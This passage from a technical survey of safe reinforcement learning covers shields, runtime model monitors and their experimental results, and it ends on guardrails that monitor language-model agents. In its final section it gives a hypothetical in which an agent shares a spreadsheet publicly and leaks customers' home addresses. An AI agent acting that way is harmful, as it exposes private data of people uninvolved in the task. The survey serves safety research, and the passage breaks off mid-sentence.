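Nobody can write down a complete Markov decision process for an Atari game played from screen images. Bounded prescience shielding doesn't need one because it tries out future actions in a copy of the game. In the worst case it must examine every sequence of actions, which means about 1.9 million sequences for Atari's 18 actions and a horizon of five steps. Latent shielding uses a learned world model instead of the game and looks 15 steps ahead.

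Goodall and Belardinelli developed latent shielding into approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) in 2023, with the bounds on model error and sampling error discussed earlier. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent plays, and the program trains DreamerV3 on the results. Experts supply labels for unsafe states, and an additional network learns to predict a cost, which is 0 in safe states and $C$ in unsafe ones.
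2. Inside the learned model, the program trains a task policy to collect reward and a backup policy to keep the cost low.
3. Before each real step, the task policy proposes an action. The program simulates it 512 times, and the task policy picks the later actions in each rollout, which lasts 15 steps.
4. A safety critic, which is a network that estimates future costs, covers the time after step 15. The program adds this estimate to the discounted costs in the rollout and counts the rollout as safe if the total is below $\gamma^{29}C$.
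5. If at least 99 percent of the rollouts are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

A violation at step $t$ adds a penalty of $\gamma^{t-1}C$, so a rollout reaches the threshold if the violation occurs by step 30 but not if it occurs later. The rule permits a 10 percent risk, but the program allows an estimated risk of only 1 percent, which leaves 9 percentage points for errors in the estimate. It therefore rejects an action if at least six of 512 rollouts are unsafe.

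The critic is less sensitive than this suggests, because it estimates an average cost. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the threshold is about $0.92\,C$. If a rollout ends in a state with a 50 percent chance of an immediate violation, an accurate critic estimates about $0.5\,C$, and the program counts the rollout as safe. A violation beyond step 15 has to be more than 90 percent likely for the program to count the rollout as unsafe. The program also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because overestimates would make the shield too conservative.

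The program doesn't check the backup policy's action either. Early in training, the backup policy may be no safer than the task policy.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games, with 10 million steps of play per agent. They compared it with DreamerV3 alone, with DreamerV3 plus an adaptive penalty for violations, and with two model-free agents. The table shows the total number of violations during training:

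| Game | DreamerV3 alone | With penalty | With AMBS | Better model-free agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 24,019 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 188,363 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 108,000 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 284,909 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 53,516 |

AMBS reduced violations compared with DreamerV3 alone, by amounts ranging from 21 percent in Enduro to 97 percent in KungFuMaster. In Enduro, a car-racing game, both model-free agents had fewer violations than AMBS. The best score in Seaquest rose from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because a submarine that avoids being hit survives longer and collects more points. However, each result comes from a single training run, so some differences may be due to chance. Even the lowest total is nearly 11,000 violations, which is acceptable only in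 a simulation.

### Braking at the same spot forever

Safety and reward mostly coincide in these games, but they conflict in the warehouse because the ramp is faster. Goodall and Belardinelli encountered this problem in 2024 in Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks in which the shortest way to a goal may lead through a hazard. The task policy selects an action that would drive through the hazard, the shield brakes instead, and the task policy selects the same action at the next step. It trains in the world model without the shield, so nothing in its training discourages that choice.

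Their simplest remedy is to subtract a multiple of the predicted cost from the return while the task policy trains. Two more elaborate versions also reduce the influence of unsafe actions, or of rollouts that end in a violation, on the training. The table compares AMBS plus the simple penalty with DreamerV3 plus the adaptive penalty, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Violations, AMBS | Violations, DreamerV3 | Return, AMBS | Return, DreamerV3 |
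|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield cut violations by 43 to 63 percent but reduced the return on every task. In runs ten times as long on PointGoal1, the version with the simple penalty became unstable, while the two more elaborate versions did not.

### Whether the backup policy can still rescue the agent

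AMBS predicts what will happen if the task policy remains in control. If that policy is heading for the ramp, the shield may intervene 20 steps before the robot gets there, although the robot could still turn off at any point on the way. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action *once* and the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. The robot may then approach the ramp until the last point at which the backup policy can turn it away.

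The backup policy is trained only to avoid violations. It receives a penalty of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The penalty is not discounted over the steps before the violation, so a violation at step 200 counts as much as one at step 2. Minimising this penalty is equivalent to maximising the probability of never violating the rule. RECREG handles rules that depend on past events by training both policies on pairs of environment state and automaton state.

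The method has three modes, for different amounts of prior knowledge:

- In exact mode, the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are unknown. The program calculates the safest possible backup policy and the risk of every action before training starts.
- In model-based mode, the program estimates the transition probabilities from counts and calculates or simulates the risk in the resulting model.
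- In model-free mode, the program learns the risk directly. After each real step, it updates its estimate of the chance of a violation within $n$ steps, using its estimate for $n-1$ steps in the next state.

The last two modes look only a finite number of steps ahead, so any action that is too risky must be detectable as such within those steps. This condition holds for a car that can no longer stop in time and for a submarine that will run out of oxygen. It may fail for slow damage, such as wear on the robot's brakes.

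### Spending a risk budget

To limit the risk of a whole trip, RECREG divides a total risk $\epsilon$ into limits $\epsilon_0, \epsilon_1, \dots$ for the individual steps, which may add up to at most $\epsilon$. One suitable series is

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so the limits add up to exactly $\epsilon$ if the agent never stops. For a total risk of 0.05, the limit is 0.0304 at the first step, 0.0076 at the second and 0.0003 at the tenth.

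Suppose entering the ramp and then letting the backup policy drive carries a 2 percent risk of sliding. The shield permits the ramp if the robot reaches it on the first step of its trip, but rejects it one step later. By the tenth step, the shield rejects any action with a risk above about 0.03 percent. If the trip's length is known, the shield could instead split the total allowed risk evenly across the steps, but each step of a ten-step trip would then get only 0.5 percent, and the shield would never permit the ramp.

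Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk stays within $\epsilon$ if the step limits add up to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup policy's risk from the start is below $\epsilon$. These conditions aren't quite enough. The proof adds up the risks of the permitted actions but omits the backup policy's risk on steps where the shield rejects the proposed action.

For example, suppose the first step of every trip crosses a wet patch, where the robot slides with probability 0.04 whatever it does. This is below 0.05 but above the first step's limit of 0.0304, so the shield hands control to the backup policy. If the robot gets across, the floor is dry and the backup policy has no further risk. The task policy can then resume and use all the later limits, which add up to 0.0196, so the total risk can reach 0.059. To keep the total risk below 0.05, the step limits and the backup policy's initial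 risk must add up to at most 0.05. If the backup policy starts with no risk, the original condition is enough.

For practical use, Goodall and Belardinelli describe a running budget that is less strict than either fixed series. The budget starts at the full $\epsilon$, and after each step the program subtracts only the risk of a violation at that step. Because the agent has survived the step, the program then divides the remainder by the probability of surviving it. If the robot starts with 5 percent and takes an action with an immediate risk of 1 percent, it has $(0.05-0.01)/0.99$, or about 4 percent, left.

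This budget can permit too much risk. Suppose that an action takes the robot to a wet floor or a dry floor with equal probability. On the wet floor the robot slides 10 percent of the time even under the backup policy, and on the dry floor it never slides under that policy. The action's risk is then 5 percent, so the shield permits it. Nothing can go wrong during that step itself, so the robot still has its full 5 percent budget afterwards. If it uses this budget on the dry floor, its total risk is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 7.5$ percent. This is the problem that Heck and colleagues identified, since the budget counts only the risk on the path taken. The step limits also add up to more than $\epsilon$, so the theorem does not apply.

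ProbShield, a method from 2025, avoids using the same risk allowance twice by assigning a share of the remaining allowance to each possible next state. In the example, it would have to reserve all of it for the wet floor. However, the agent has to learn a more complicated set of actions.

### What the agent learns from a rejection

RECREG also deals with task policies that keep proposing forbidden actions. When the shield rejects an action, RECREG updates the task policy's estimate for it as if it had earned no immediate or future reward. The agent then takes the backup policy's action and learns from its real result as well. Recovery RL, a similar method from 2021, credits the result of the backup action to the action the task policy proposed, so a forbidden action can look valuable if the backup policy reaches the goal.

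The value of zero discourages a rejected action only if permitted actions have higher values, so the convergence proof requires rewards that are never negative. The warehouse robot, however, loses a point per step. If a delivery earned only 5 points, the ten-step corridor would have a value of $5 - 10 = -5$, which is lower than the rejected ramp's value of 0. The robot would keep proposing the ramp, and the shield would keep rejecting it.

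RECREG's Media Streaming test environment has this problem. The agent must keep a data buffer from running empty, and it loses a point whenever it fills the buffer quickly. The convergence proof does not cover this task unless the program shifts these rewards. The safety argument still applies because it holds for any task policy.

### Billions of steps into the lava

In model-based mode, the guarantee requires the same kind of bound on model error as AMBS. For a horizon $H$ and a safety margin $\epsilon'$ smaller than the step limit, the model's one-step error must be at most $\epsilon'/H$ for every state and action. The shield then permits an action only if its estimated risk is at least $\epsilon'$ below the step limit.

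Bridge Crossing, another test environment, shows how much data this takes. The agent crosses a slippery grid of 400 cells and must not step into lava. The permitted total risk is 0.05, a trip can last 400 steps, and the shield looks four steps ahead. Dividing the risk evenly gives each step a limit of 0.000125, so the model error must be below about 0.00003. With at most five possible next cells, the Weissman bound requires about 8 billion tries of each state-action pair for 99 percent confidence, including stepping into the lava from every cell beside it.

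Fewer tries may be enough in practice, but requiring the agent to try every action in every state is a more basic problem, because the guarantee begins only after the agent has repeatedly taken the unsafe actions the shield is meant to prevent. The guarantee therefore does not cover early learning. The convergence theorem for the model-based and model-free modes has a similar problem, because its proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent can meet this condition only if the shield lets some forbidden actions through or the data come from a simulator. The safety guarantee in exact mode does not need such data.

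The program can at least reuse the same experience for every automaton state. A slide on the ramp is equally likely whether or not a warning is pending, so one real crossing can update both cases. On a task with a 22-state automaton, Goodall and Belardinelli found that the model-free mode learned slowly without this reuse and had a low probability of staying safe.

Goodall and Belardinelli also used far fewer rollouts than their theory requires. For the margin of 0.0005 and failure probability of 0.0001 that they list, their formula gives about 79 million rollouts per check, but they used 8,124. Their good test results are therefore experimental findings that the theorem does not predict.

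### The small test environments

The tests used grid worlds, the buffer task and a small version of Pacman, all from MASA-Safe-RL, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning. Goodall and Belardinelli ran each method ten times and measured the share of safe episodes among the last 100 in training. These figures do not include harm the agents did earlier in training.

In exact mode, they compared RECREG with ProbShield, which also requires known probabilities:

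| Environment | Required safety | Safety, RECREG | Safety, ProbShield | Return, RECREG | Return, ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colour Bomb V2 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward on all four. However, its safety of 0.951 on Media Streaming is one standard error (0.009) below the required 0.96. ProbShield's safety of 0.985 on Colour Bomb V2, a grid world where the agent must react correctly after touching a bomb, is also below its requirement, but within sampling error. Chance may well explain both shortfalls. RECREG's running budget could also have contributed to its shortfall, because it can permit more than the total risk.

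The description of the Colour Bomb V2 environment gives the required level as 0.975, but the results list it as 0.99. With the 0.975 requirement, the model-based and model-free modes met the required level in most of the nine tests. With 0.99, each mode met it in only five. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that deviations occur mainly in the larger environments.

Mini Pacman, with 8,124 states, is the largest environment. The agent has to collect food and avoid a ghost in 99 percent of episodes. The method listed in the results only as RECREG, presumably the version without a model, avoided the ghost in 89.4 percent of episodes and earned 0.912 out of a possible 1. The model-based version avoided it in 98.4 percent but earned only 0.063, so the agent stayed fairly safe mainly by leaving the food alone. Ordinary Q-learning, with no safety measure, earned 0.989 but avoided the ghost in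 only 39.6 percent of episodes.

Shielding was not always the best choice. On a simpler grid world with a required safety of 0.95, three methods that limit the average cost all met the requirement and earned the full reward of 1.0, while the two RECREG modes earned 0.91 and 0.71. RECREG had a clearer advantage on Colour Bomb V2 with the 22-state rule, where it stayed safe in about 98 to 99.6 percent of episodes. Q-learning with a penalty stayed safe in 94.7 percent and earned less reward.

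Checking the model also takes time. On Mini Pacman, the exact and model-free modes ran at about 2,600 steps per second. Model-based mode ran at 250 steps per second with an exact calculation and 27 with 10,000 sampled rollouts. The slowest version would be fast enough for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, but it would have to handle a warehouse far larger than Mini Pacman.

### Seaquest

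For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3. The world model's memory summarises what has happened so far, so a network can predict violations of history-dependent rules without receiving the automaton state. At each step, the program runs 512 rollouts that start with the proposed action and then follow the backup policy.

In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Under the first rule, it may surface only with a diver on board, must not run out of oxygen and must not be hit. Under the second, it must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The table shows averages over five runs, with violation rates in units of $10^{-4}$:

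| Agent | Return, rule 1 | Violation rate, rule 1 | Return, rule 2 | Violation rate, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

Both shields reduced violations of the second rule by more than 85 percent without lowering the return. They made less difference to the first rule because it largely describes good play, which an agent without a shield already follows fairly well. Two model-free methods with cost limits had much lower returns than DreamerV3 alone and mostly higher violation rates.

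RECREG scored higher than AMBS under both rules, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. Its lead was 790 points under the first rule, about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, and 220 points under the second, well within one standard error. AMBS had slightly fewer violations under both rules. Goodall and Belardinelli call the two methods "almost inseparable" in Safety Gym.

The Seaquest agent also has no risk budget. It uses a fixed limit of 0.01 at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the limits can add up to 270. The theorem about total risk requires them to add up to less than 1, so it provides no guarantee here.

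### Smoothness in place of visits

A table of counts treats each state separately, so it needs many visits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), by the same two authors, instead uses Gaussian processes, so that one visit also counts as evidence about similar states. In the earlier example, a single crossing at 0.5 metres per second reduces the variance at 0.6 metres per second from 1 to 0.23, whereas it would not change the estimate for 0.6 in a table with a separate row for each speed.

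In return, the method assumes that the dynamics are as smooth as the chosen kernel implies. RECREG's tables don't need this assumption, but they require a manageable number of distinct states.

The standard Gaussian process also predicts a single bell curve, which can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose the robot arrives with no drift on 95 percent of crossings and slides two metres sideways on the other 5 percent. Under a bell curve with the same mean and variance, the probability of drifting more than one metre is about 2 percent. If the work area starts one metre from the robot's path and the shield's risk limit is 3 percent, the shield permits the ramp although the true risk is 5 percent.

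Counts would eventually give the correct 5 percent, as long as the ramp stays the same. But suppose the robot has recorded 10,000 crossings without a slide, and then someone waxes the floor, which raises the slide probability to 20 percent. After 500 more crossings and about 100 slides, the estimate is still only 0.95 percent. A shield with a limit of 1 percent would have permitted almost all of those 500 crossings.

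## Detecting that the model no longer fits the world

In the last example, a shield permitted almost 500 crossings of a newly waxed ramp because 10,000 older crossings outweighed the new evidence. A monitor that compared recent slides with the old estimate could have reacted much sooner. After 10,000 crossings without a slide, the slide probability is below 0.0003 with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the probability of two slides within ten crossings is about four in a million, so seeing two would be strong evidence that the ramp has changed. The waxed ramp causes a slide on one crossing in five, so the second slide comes after ten crossings on average. Discarding the old counts at that point would have prevented nearly all of the roughly 100 slides.

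The monitor in this section compares each observed outcome with what the model allows, whereas those in earlier sections compare the agent's behaviour with a safety rule. An agent needs both kinds, because a safety check that relies on a wrong model can permit a harmful action.

Still, both slides are accidents, and the comparison is more useful if harmless events can reveal the same mismatch, such as the robot taking longer than predicted to brake on an empty stretch of floor. Models of physical motion suit this purpose because they predict something measurable at every step.

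### A monitor derived from a proof

Engineers prove that a controller is safe using a model of the machine. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for checking during operation whether the proof still applies. Its running example is a water tank. A controller reads the amount of water $x$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and then sets the flow $f$, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. The pipes carry at most 1 litre per second. In the model, the amount of water changes at exactly the rate $f$. If the controller never chooses a flow above $(m-x)/\varepsilon$, the water cannot exceed the maximum $m$ before the next reading, and a theorem prover can verify that the tank never overflows.

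This result carries over to the real tank only while the tank behaves like the model. Given two successive readings $x$ and $x^+$, taken $t$ seconds apart, the monitor has to decide whether the model could have produced that step. The model contains loops and differential equations, so answering the question from scratch would take too long. ModelPlex does the difficult part in advance. A theorem prover reduces the question to arithmetic and supplies a proof that the reduction is correct. For the tank, the result is

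$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f\,t, \qquad x \ge 0,\quad x^+ \ge 0,\quad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon.$$

During operation, the program only has to insert the measured numbers. Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors in this way:

- The controller monitor checks the condition on $f$ before the valve moves. If the flow is too high, a fallback action from the verified controller replaces it.
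- The model monitor checks all the conditions at the next reading. If one fails, the proof no longer covers the tank, and the fallback controller takes over.
- The prediction monitor checks, before the valve moves, whether the tank would stay safe even if its behaviour differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres and contains 9, and the next reading is two seconds away. The controller may add water at up to 0.5 litres per second. It chooses 0.4, so the model predicts 9.8 litres. But a faulty valve lets in another 0.3 litres per second, which brings the total to 10.4 litres, and the tank overflows. The model monitor detects the mismatch only at the next reading, after the overflow has started.

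A prediction monitor that allowed for an error of 0.3 litres per second would have limited the flow to 0.2, and the tank would not have overflowed. If it had allowed for an error of only 0.1, it would have permitted the flow of 0.4. The designer therefore has to know roughly how wrong the model can be. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

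The equation $x^+ = x + f\,t$ also needs some slack, because real readings almost never match it exactly. Too little slack causes constant false alarms, while too much hides small faults.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, evaluated verified monitors of this type on ordinary robot hardware.

### What a learner may do after a mismatch

The tank's controller does not learn. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combine the controller monitor and the model monitor with a learning agent, in a method they call justified speculative control. At each step, the program does the following:

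1. It checks whether the last transition fits the model.
2. If so, the agent may choose only among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If not, the agent may choose any action.
4. The agent acts and learns from the result.

If the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches provably satisfies the safety property, even during training. The proof works for any reinforcement learning algorithm because it depends only on which actions the agent may take.

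Step 3 removes all restrictions in the situations that the designer understands least. Fulton and Platzer argue that a wrong model no longer justifies the restrictions. They are right, but an arbitrary action may still be unsafe, and ModelPlex switches to a fallback action in the same situation. One variant of Fulton and Platzer's method rewards the agent, after a mismatch, for getting closer to states that the model describes.

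They tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, first in a simulation that matched the model and then in one that moved the cars two units closer together on 5 percent of steps. The table shows how the learned policies performed from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps:

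| Simulation | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random shifts | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random shifts | Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes, but the car mostly stayed safe by braking so much that it fell too far behind the car in front. It managed to follow at a steady distance for fewer than 4 percent of the starting states. Q-learning was also a weak baseline, as it still crashed for 82 percent of the starting states.

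Each random shift affects only one step, so the next transition usually fits the model again and the restrictions return. The test therefore provides little evidence about a lasting change such as worn brakes. The variant that steers back towards modelled states did slightly better when shifts were frequent. With shifts on half of all steps, it crashed from 34 starting states, compared with 41 for the original method.

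### Keeping several models

If a change lasts, the agent needs a better model. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with a finite set of candidate models, each with its own monitors and a controller that has a safety proof. The designer can generate candidates with automatic edits that change a model and its proof together. For example, one edit adds a disturbance to the equations, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A further procedure builds a model from recorded data.

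The algorithm, called µlearning, repeats three steps:

1. Remove every model whose monitor rejects the last transition.
2. Find the actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
3. Choose one of these actions, carry it out and learn from the reward.

Suppose the warehouse robot has one model for a dry floor, where it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and one for a wet floor, where it brakes at 1. Its stopping distance from speed $v$ with braking rate $b$ is $v^2/(2b)$. If the robot is 1.5 metres from the line around the work area, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is 2.4 metres per second on a dry floor and 1.7 on a wet one. As long as both models remain possible, its speed limit is 1.7 metres per second.

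The robot can find out which model is right without going near the line. After braking for half a second from 1 metre per second, it will have stopped on a dry floor but will still be moving at 0.5 metres per second on a wet one. If it stops, the program removes the wet-floor model and raises the speed limit to 2.4.

The safety theorem states that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. Step 1 never removes the accurate model, because every observation fits it. Every action permitted in step 2 is therefore safe under that model, so the next state is safe, and the same argument applies from that state. µlearning removes a model after a single conflicting observation, whereas the Bayesian guardrail described earlier lowers a theory's weight gradually.

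The theorem also requires that at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. There may be no such action if the robot is too close to a cart ahead to stop, and one model predicts that the cart will swerve left while another predicts that it will swerve right.

An active version of the algorithm favours actions that can rule out a model, such as the braking test. If every wrong model can be ruled out in every state by an action that is safe under all the candidate models, the probability of keeping a wrong model tends to zero. Without such actions, the agent may remain more cautious than necessary, but it stays safe.

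Fulton and Platzer tested µlearning on the cruise-control task with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, µlearning had no crashes, while justified speculative control had 204, and µlearning earned much more reward. In another simulation, a car had to cross an intersection with other traffic and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. After the intersection, the program restored the full set of models, because the observations made there did not help predict what the pedestrian would do.

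These experiments included the true model among the candidates by design, so they do not show what happens when it is missing. Suppose someone has waxed the floor and the robot now brakes at only 0.5 metres per second squared. After the braking test it is still moving at 0.75 metres per second, which fits neither model, so the program removes both. With no models left, every action counts as "safe under all the remaining models", and the published algorithm, followed literally, would permit any of them. A designer should add a rule that stops the robot when the set of models is empty.

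A wrong model is harder to notice when it has fit every observation so far. If the wax covers only the ramp, a braking test in the corridor rules out the wet-floor model and leaves the dry-floor one. The program then permits a speed too high for the ramp, and no monitor raises an alarm until the robot is on the wax.

### Bounds that tighten with measurements

A finite set of models is also awkward for quantities that vary continuously. If the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, a strict monitor rejects both the dry-floor model and the wet-floor one. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one model with unknown parameters and keeps bounds on their values.

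Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point on the track. The controller commands an acceleration $u$, but the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline\theta$, $\varphi$ is at most $\bar\varphi$ and the strongest braking command is $-B$, the train can stop from speed $v$ within

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\,(\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi)}.$$

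Let $B$ be 1 metre per second squared and the speed 20 metres per second. With initial bounds of $\underline\theta = 0.6$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.1$, the shield must reserve 400 metres for braking. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, 235 metres are enough, and the train may keep its speed for longer. (The shield also reserves the distance that the train covers before the next check.)

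An expert proves the shield safe once, with the bounds left as symbols, so new values do not require a new proof. The expert must also show that tightening the bounds never makes a safe state unsafe.

The measurements contain random noise, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a bound based on one measurement needs a margin of about 0.48 to keep that chance at one in a million. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to about 0.048. The program subtracts the failure probability of every new bound from a fixed safety budget. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay as they are, and the shield still protects the train but cannot loosen further.

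The agent can learn when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must make these choices without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could select the measurements that happen to support a looser shield. If an agent calculated 100 independent bounds, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and used the most permissive, that bound would have up to a 63 percent chance of being wrong. For a similar reason, the program never uses the same measurement in two control cycles.

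Feng and colleagues prove that with a safety budget of $\varepsilon$, the agent stays safe throughout its run with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the initial bounds are correct, the equations describe every transition that can occur, and the noise has the stated distribution.

In the train example, the equations treat $\theta$ and $\varphi$ as constants, and the program replaces a bound only with a tighter one. Suppose the program has established a lower bound of 0.9 on $\theta$, and then the brakes wear out and $\theta$ falls to 0.6. The shield still reserves 235 metres, but the train may now need 364. Later measurements do not correct the bound, because they would loosen it. A separate model monitor could detect the wear by checking whether the measured braking still lies within the bounds.

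A designer who expects a quantity to change can instead include the change in the model. In another of their examples, the slope of the track is unknown, but its effect on the train's acceleration changes by at most $k$ per metre. A bound measured at one place then loosens as the train moves away. If the slope adds at most 0.1 to the acceleration at the measured point and $k$ is 0.001, the bound 200 metres further on is 0.3.

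### Warning signs from neural models

A neural world model does not come with equations that an expert can use in such a proof. Designers can instead use statistical warning signs, such as disagreement within an ensemble or unusually large prediction errors. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that mismatches can also result from deliberate manipulation of data or observations.

Ensemble disagreement can provide a warning before the agent acts. Suppose five networks predict how far the robot will drift sideways on the ramp. On a familiar approach, they predict 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 centimetres, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. When the robot carries an unusually tall load, they predict 2, 15, 7, 30 and 11 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A monitor that limits the standard deviation to 3 centimetres would reject the crossing with the tall load.

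The warning fails if the networks also agree where they have little training data. This can happen when their inputs don't show the change, as with the earlier wet floor, or if clear wax looks the same on camera as the old floor.

Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to set a limit for new ones. The designer records the model's error in $n$ situations that were not part of its training data and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the limit $q$ is the error at position

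$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

With 199 recorded errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit $q$ is the 190th smallest error. If the next crossing happens under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places are above $q$, so the new error exceeds the limit with probability at most 5 percent. This bound holds however poor the networks are, but if they are very poor, the limit may be too wide to be useful.

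The necessary assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the recorded errors and the new one is equally likely. Wax breaks this assumption because larger errors become more likely once someone applies it. A change in the robot's own behaviour can also break it, as in Mittal and Gupta's experiment.

The consequences depend on how the designer uses $q$. If $q$ is 6 centimetres and the robot keeps that much extra distance from the work area, the guarantee for this margin no longer holds once the floor changes. If the program instead raises an alarm whenever a new error exceeds $q$, alarms become more frequent after the change, which makes the change detectable.

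If each error has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit on an unchanged ramp, about 50 alarms would occur in 1,000 crossings, so a single alarm is weak evidence that the ramp has changed. Three alarms in five crossings would be much stronger evidence, because if the errors are independent, this happens by chance only about once in 900 sets of five. This calculation doesn't apply to errors from successive moments of the same trip, because they usually resemble each other.

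The 5 percent is also an average over all conditions, so if one crossing in twenty is wet, the error could exceed the limit on every wet crossing.

### Models with their own reliability estimates

Delgrange proposes world models in which every learned representation has an explicit measure of its reliability. This is a research agenda without experiments. According to Delgrange, existing estimates of how well a learned model matches its environment are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. Neither assumption holds for an agent that keeps learning. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates for each region as new data arrive and passing them to the planner and the verifier.

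The agent could then use the estimates to decide how far ahead to plan, how many rollouts to run and when to start a formal check. For example, if the permitted total error is 0.05 and the estimated one-step error in a region is 0.01, the simulation lemma would limit the horizon there to five steps. The verifier would mark a shortcut that the robot has hardly ever used as uncertified.

Delgrange also suggests a way to build a new model quickly when the old one fails. If something blocks a corridor, a language model would revise the task description and write a small program that describes the changed warehouse. A verifier would check the program against the task description and return any errors for correction. The agent would then try a policy and use the new observations in the next round.

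Delgrange lists several obstacles: the generated programs may be inconsistent, verification may be too slow for repeated use, and gradual drift in the model or the task description can amplify errors. A program can also pass verification and still describe the world incorrectly. If it leaves out the forklifts in a warehouse, the verifier can correctly conclude that the robot never hits one in the model, and only observations of the real warehouse can reveal the omission.

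### When the first mismatch is the accident

Any monitor that compares predictions with outcomes can detect a mismatch only after an outcome occurs, and that outcome may already be the harm. More frequent readings help when the danger builds up gradually, as in a filling tank, but help less on the ramp, where the robot may lose its grip within a single step.

A designer can try to expose a mismatch between the model and the world in a harmless situation before it shows up in a dangerous one. For example, the robot could test its brakes at walking pace at the top of the ramp before each descent. If someone has waxed the whole ramp, the robot takes longer to stop than the model predicts, and the monitor can reject the descent. The test has to use the same surface and load as the descent, since a test in the corridor would not reveal wax on the ramp.

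The response to an alarm can fail for the same reason as the prediction. The safety proof for a full-braking fallback assumes a certain amount of grip, which the wax may have removed. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a fallback action is only a best effort without a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. A strong barrier at the foot of the ramp would protect the people in the work area even if the estimate of the robot's grip is wrong.

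## Predicting the consequences of language-model agents' actions

Software agents can also do irreversible harm. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model receives a task in words and chooses actions such as opening files, running commands or filling in web forms. Suppose the warehouse company asks one to send a supplier next week's delivery schedule. The agent finds the schedule in an internal spreadsheet, copies it to a shared folder and creates a public link to the copy. The spreadsheet's second sheet lists customers' home addresses, and deleting the link doesn't undo the leak once someone has downloaded the file.

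A guardrail is a check that can stop a proposed action, or send it back to the agent, before it takes effect. A guardrail that checks each step separately might permit all three steps, because finding, copying and sharing files are ordinary office work. Several research groups have therefore added a learned model that predicts what each action will lead to. They borrow this kind of model from model-based reinforcement learning, but the agent need not have been trained that way, because the guardrail only has to observe the agent and be able to interrupt it.

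A language-model agent can use the same cycle of predicting, checking and replacing actions as the warehouse robot, but much of the mathematics does not carry over. Crossing the ramp has two outcomes, but nobody can list all the states of a shared drive or a website. The rules are usually in ordinary language, such as "do not disclose private data", which no automaton can check directly. The predictor is often a language model too, with no known bound on its errors, and it may miss the same things as the agent. A shield chooses a replacement from actions it has already found to be safe, whereas a language-model agent usually has to generate its own, and there may not be a safe one.

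### Counting a few symbolic states

A designer can make the states countable again by ignoring almost everything about them. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, do this as follows:

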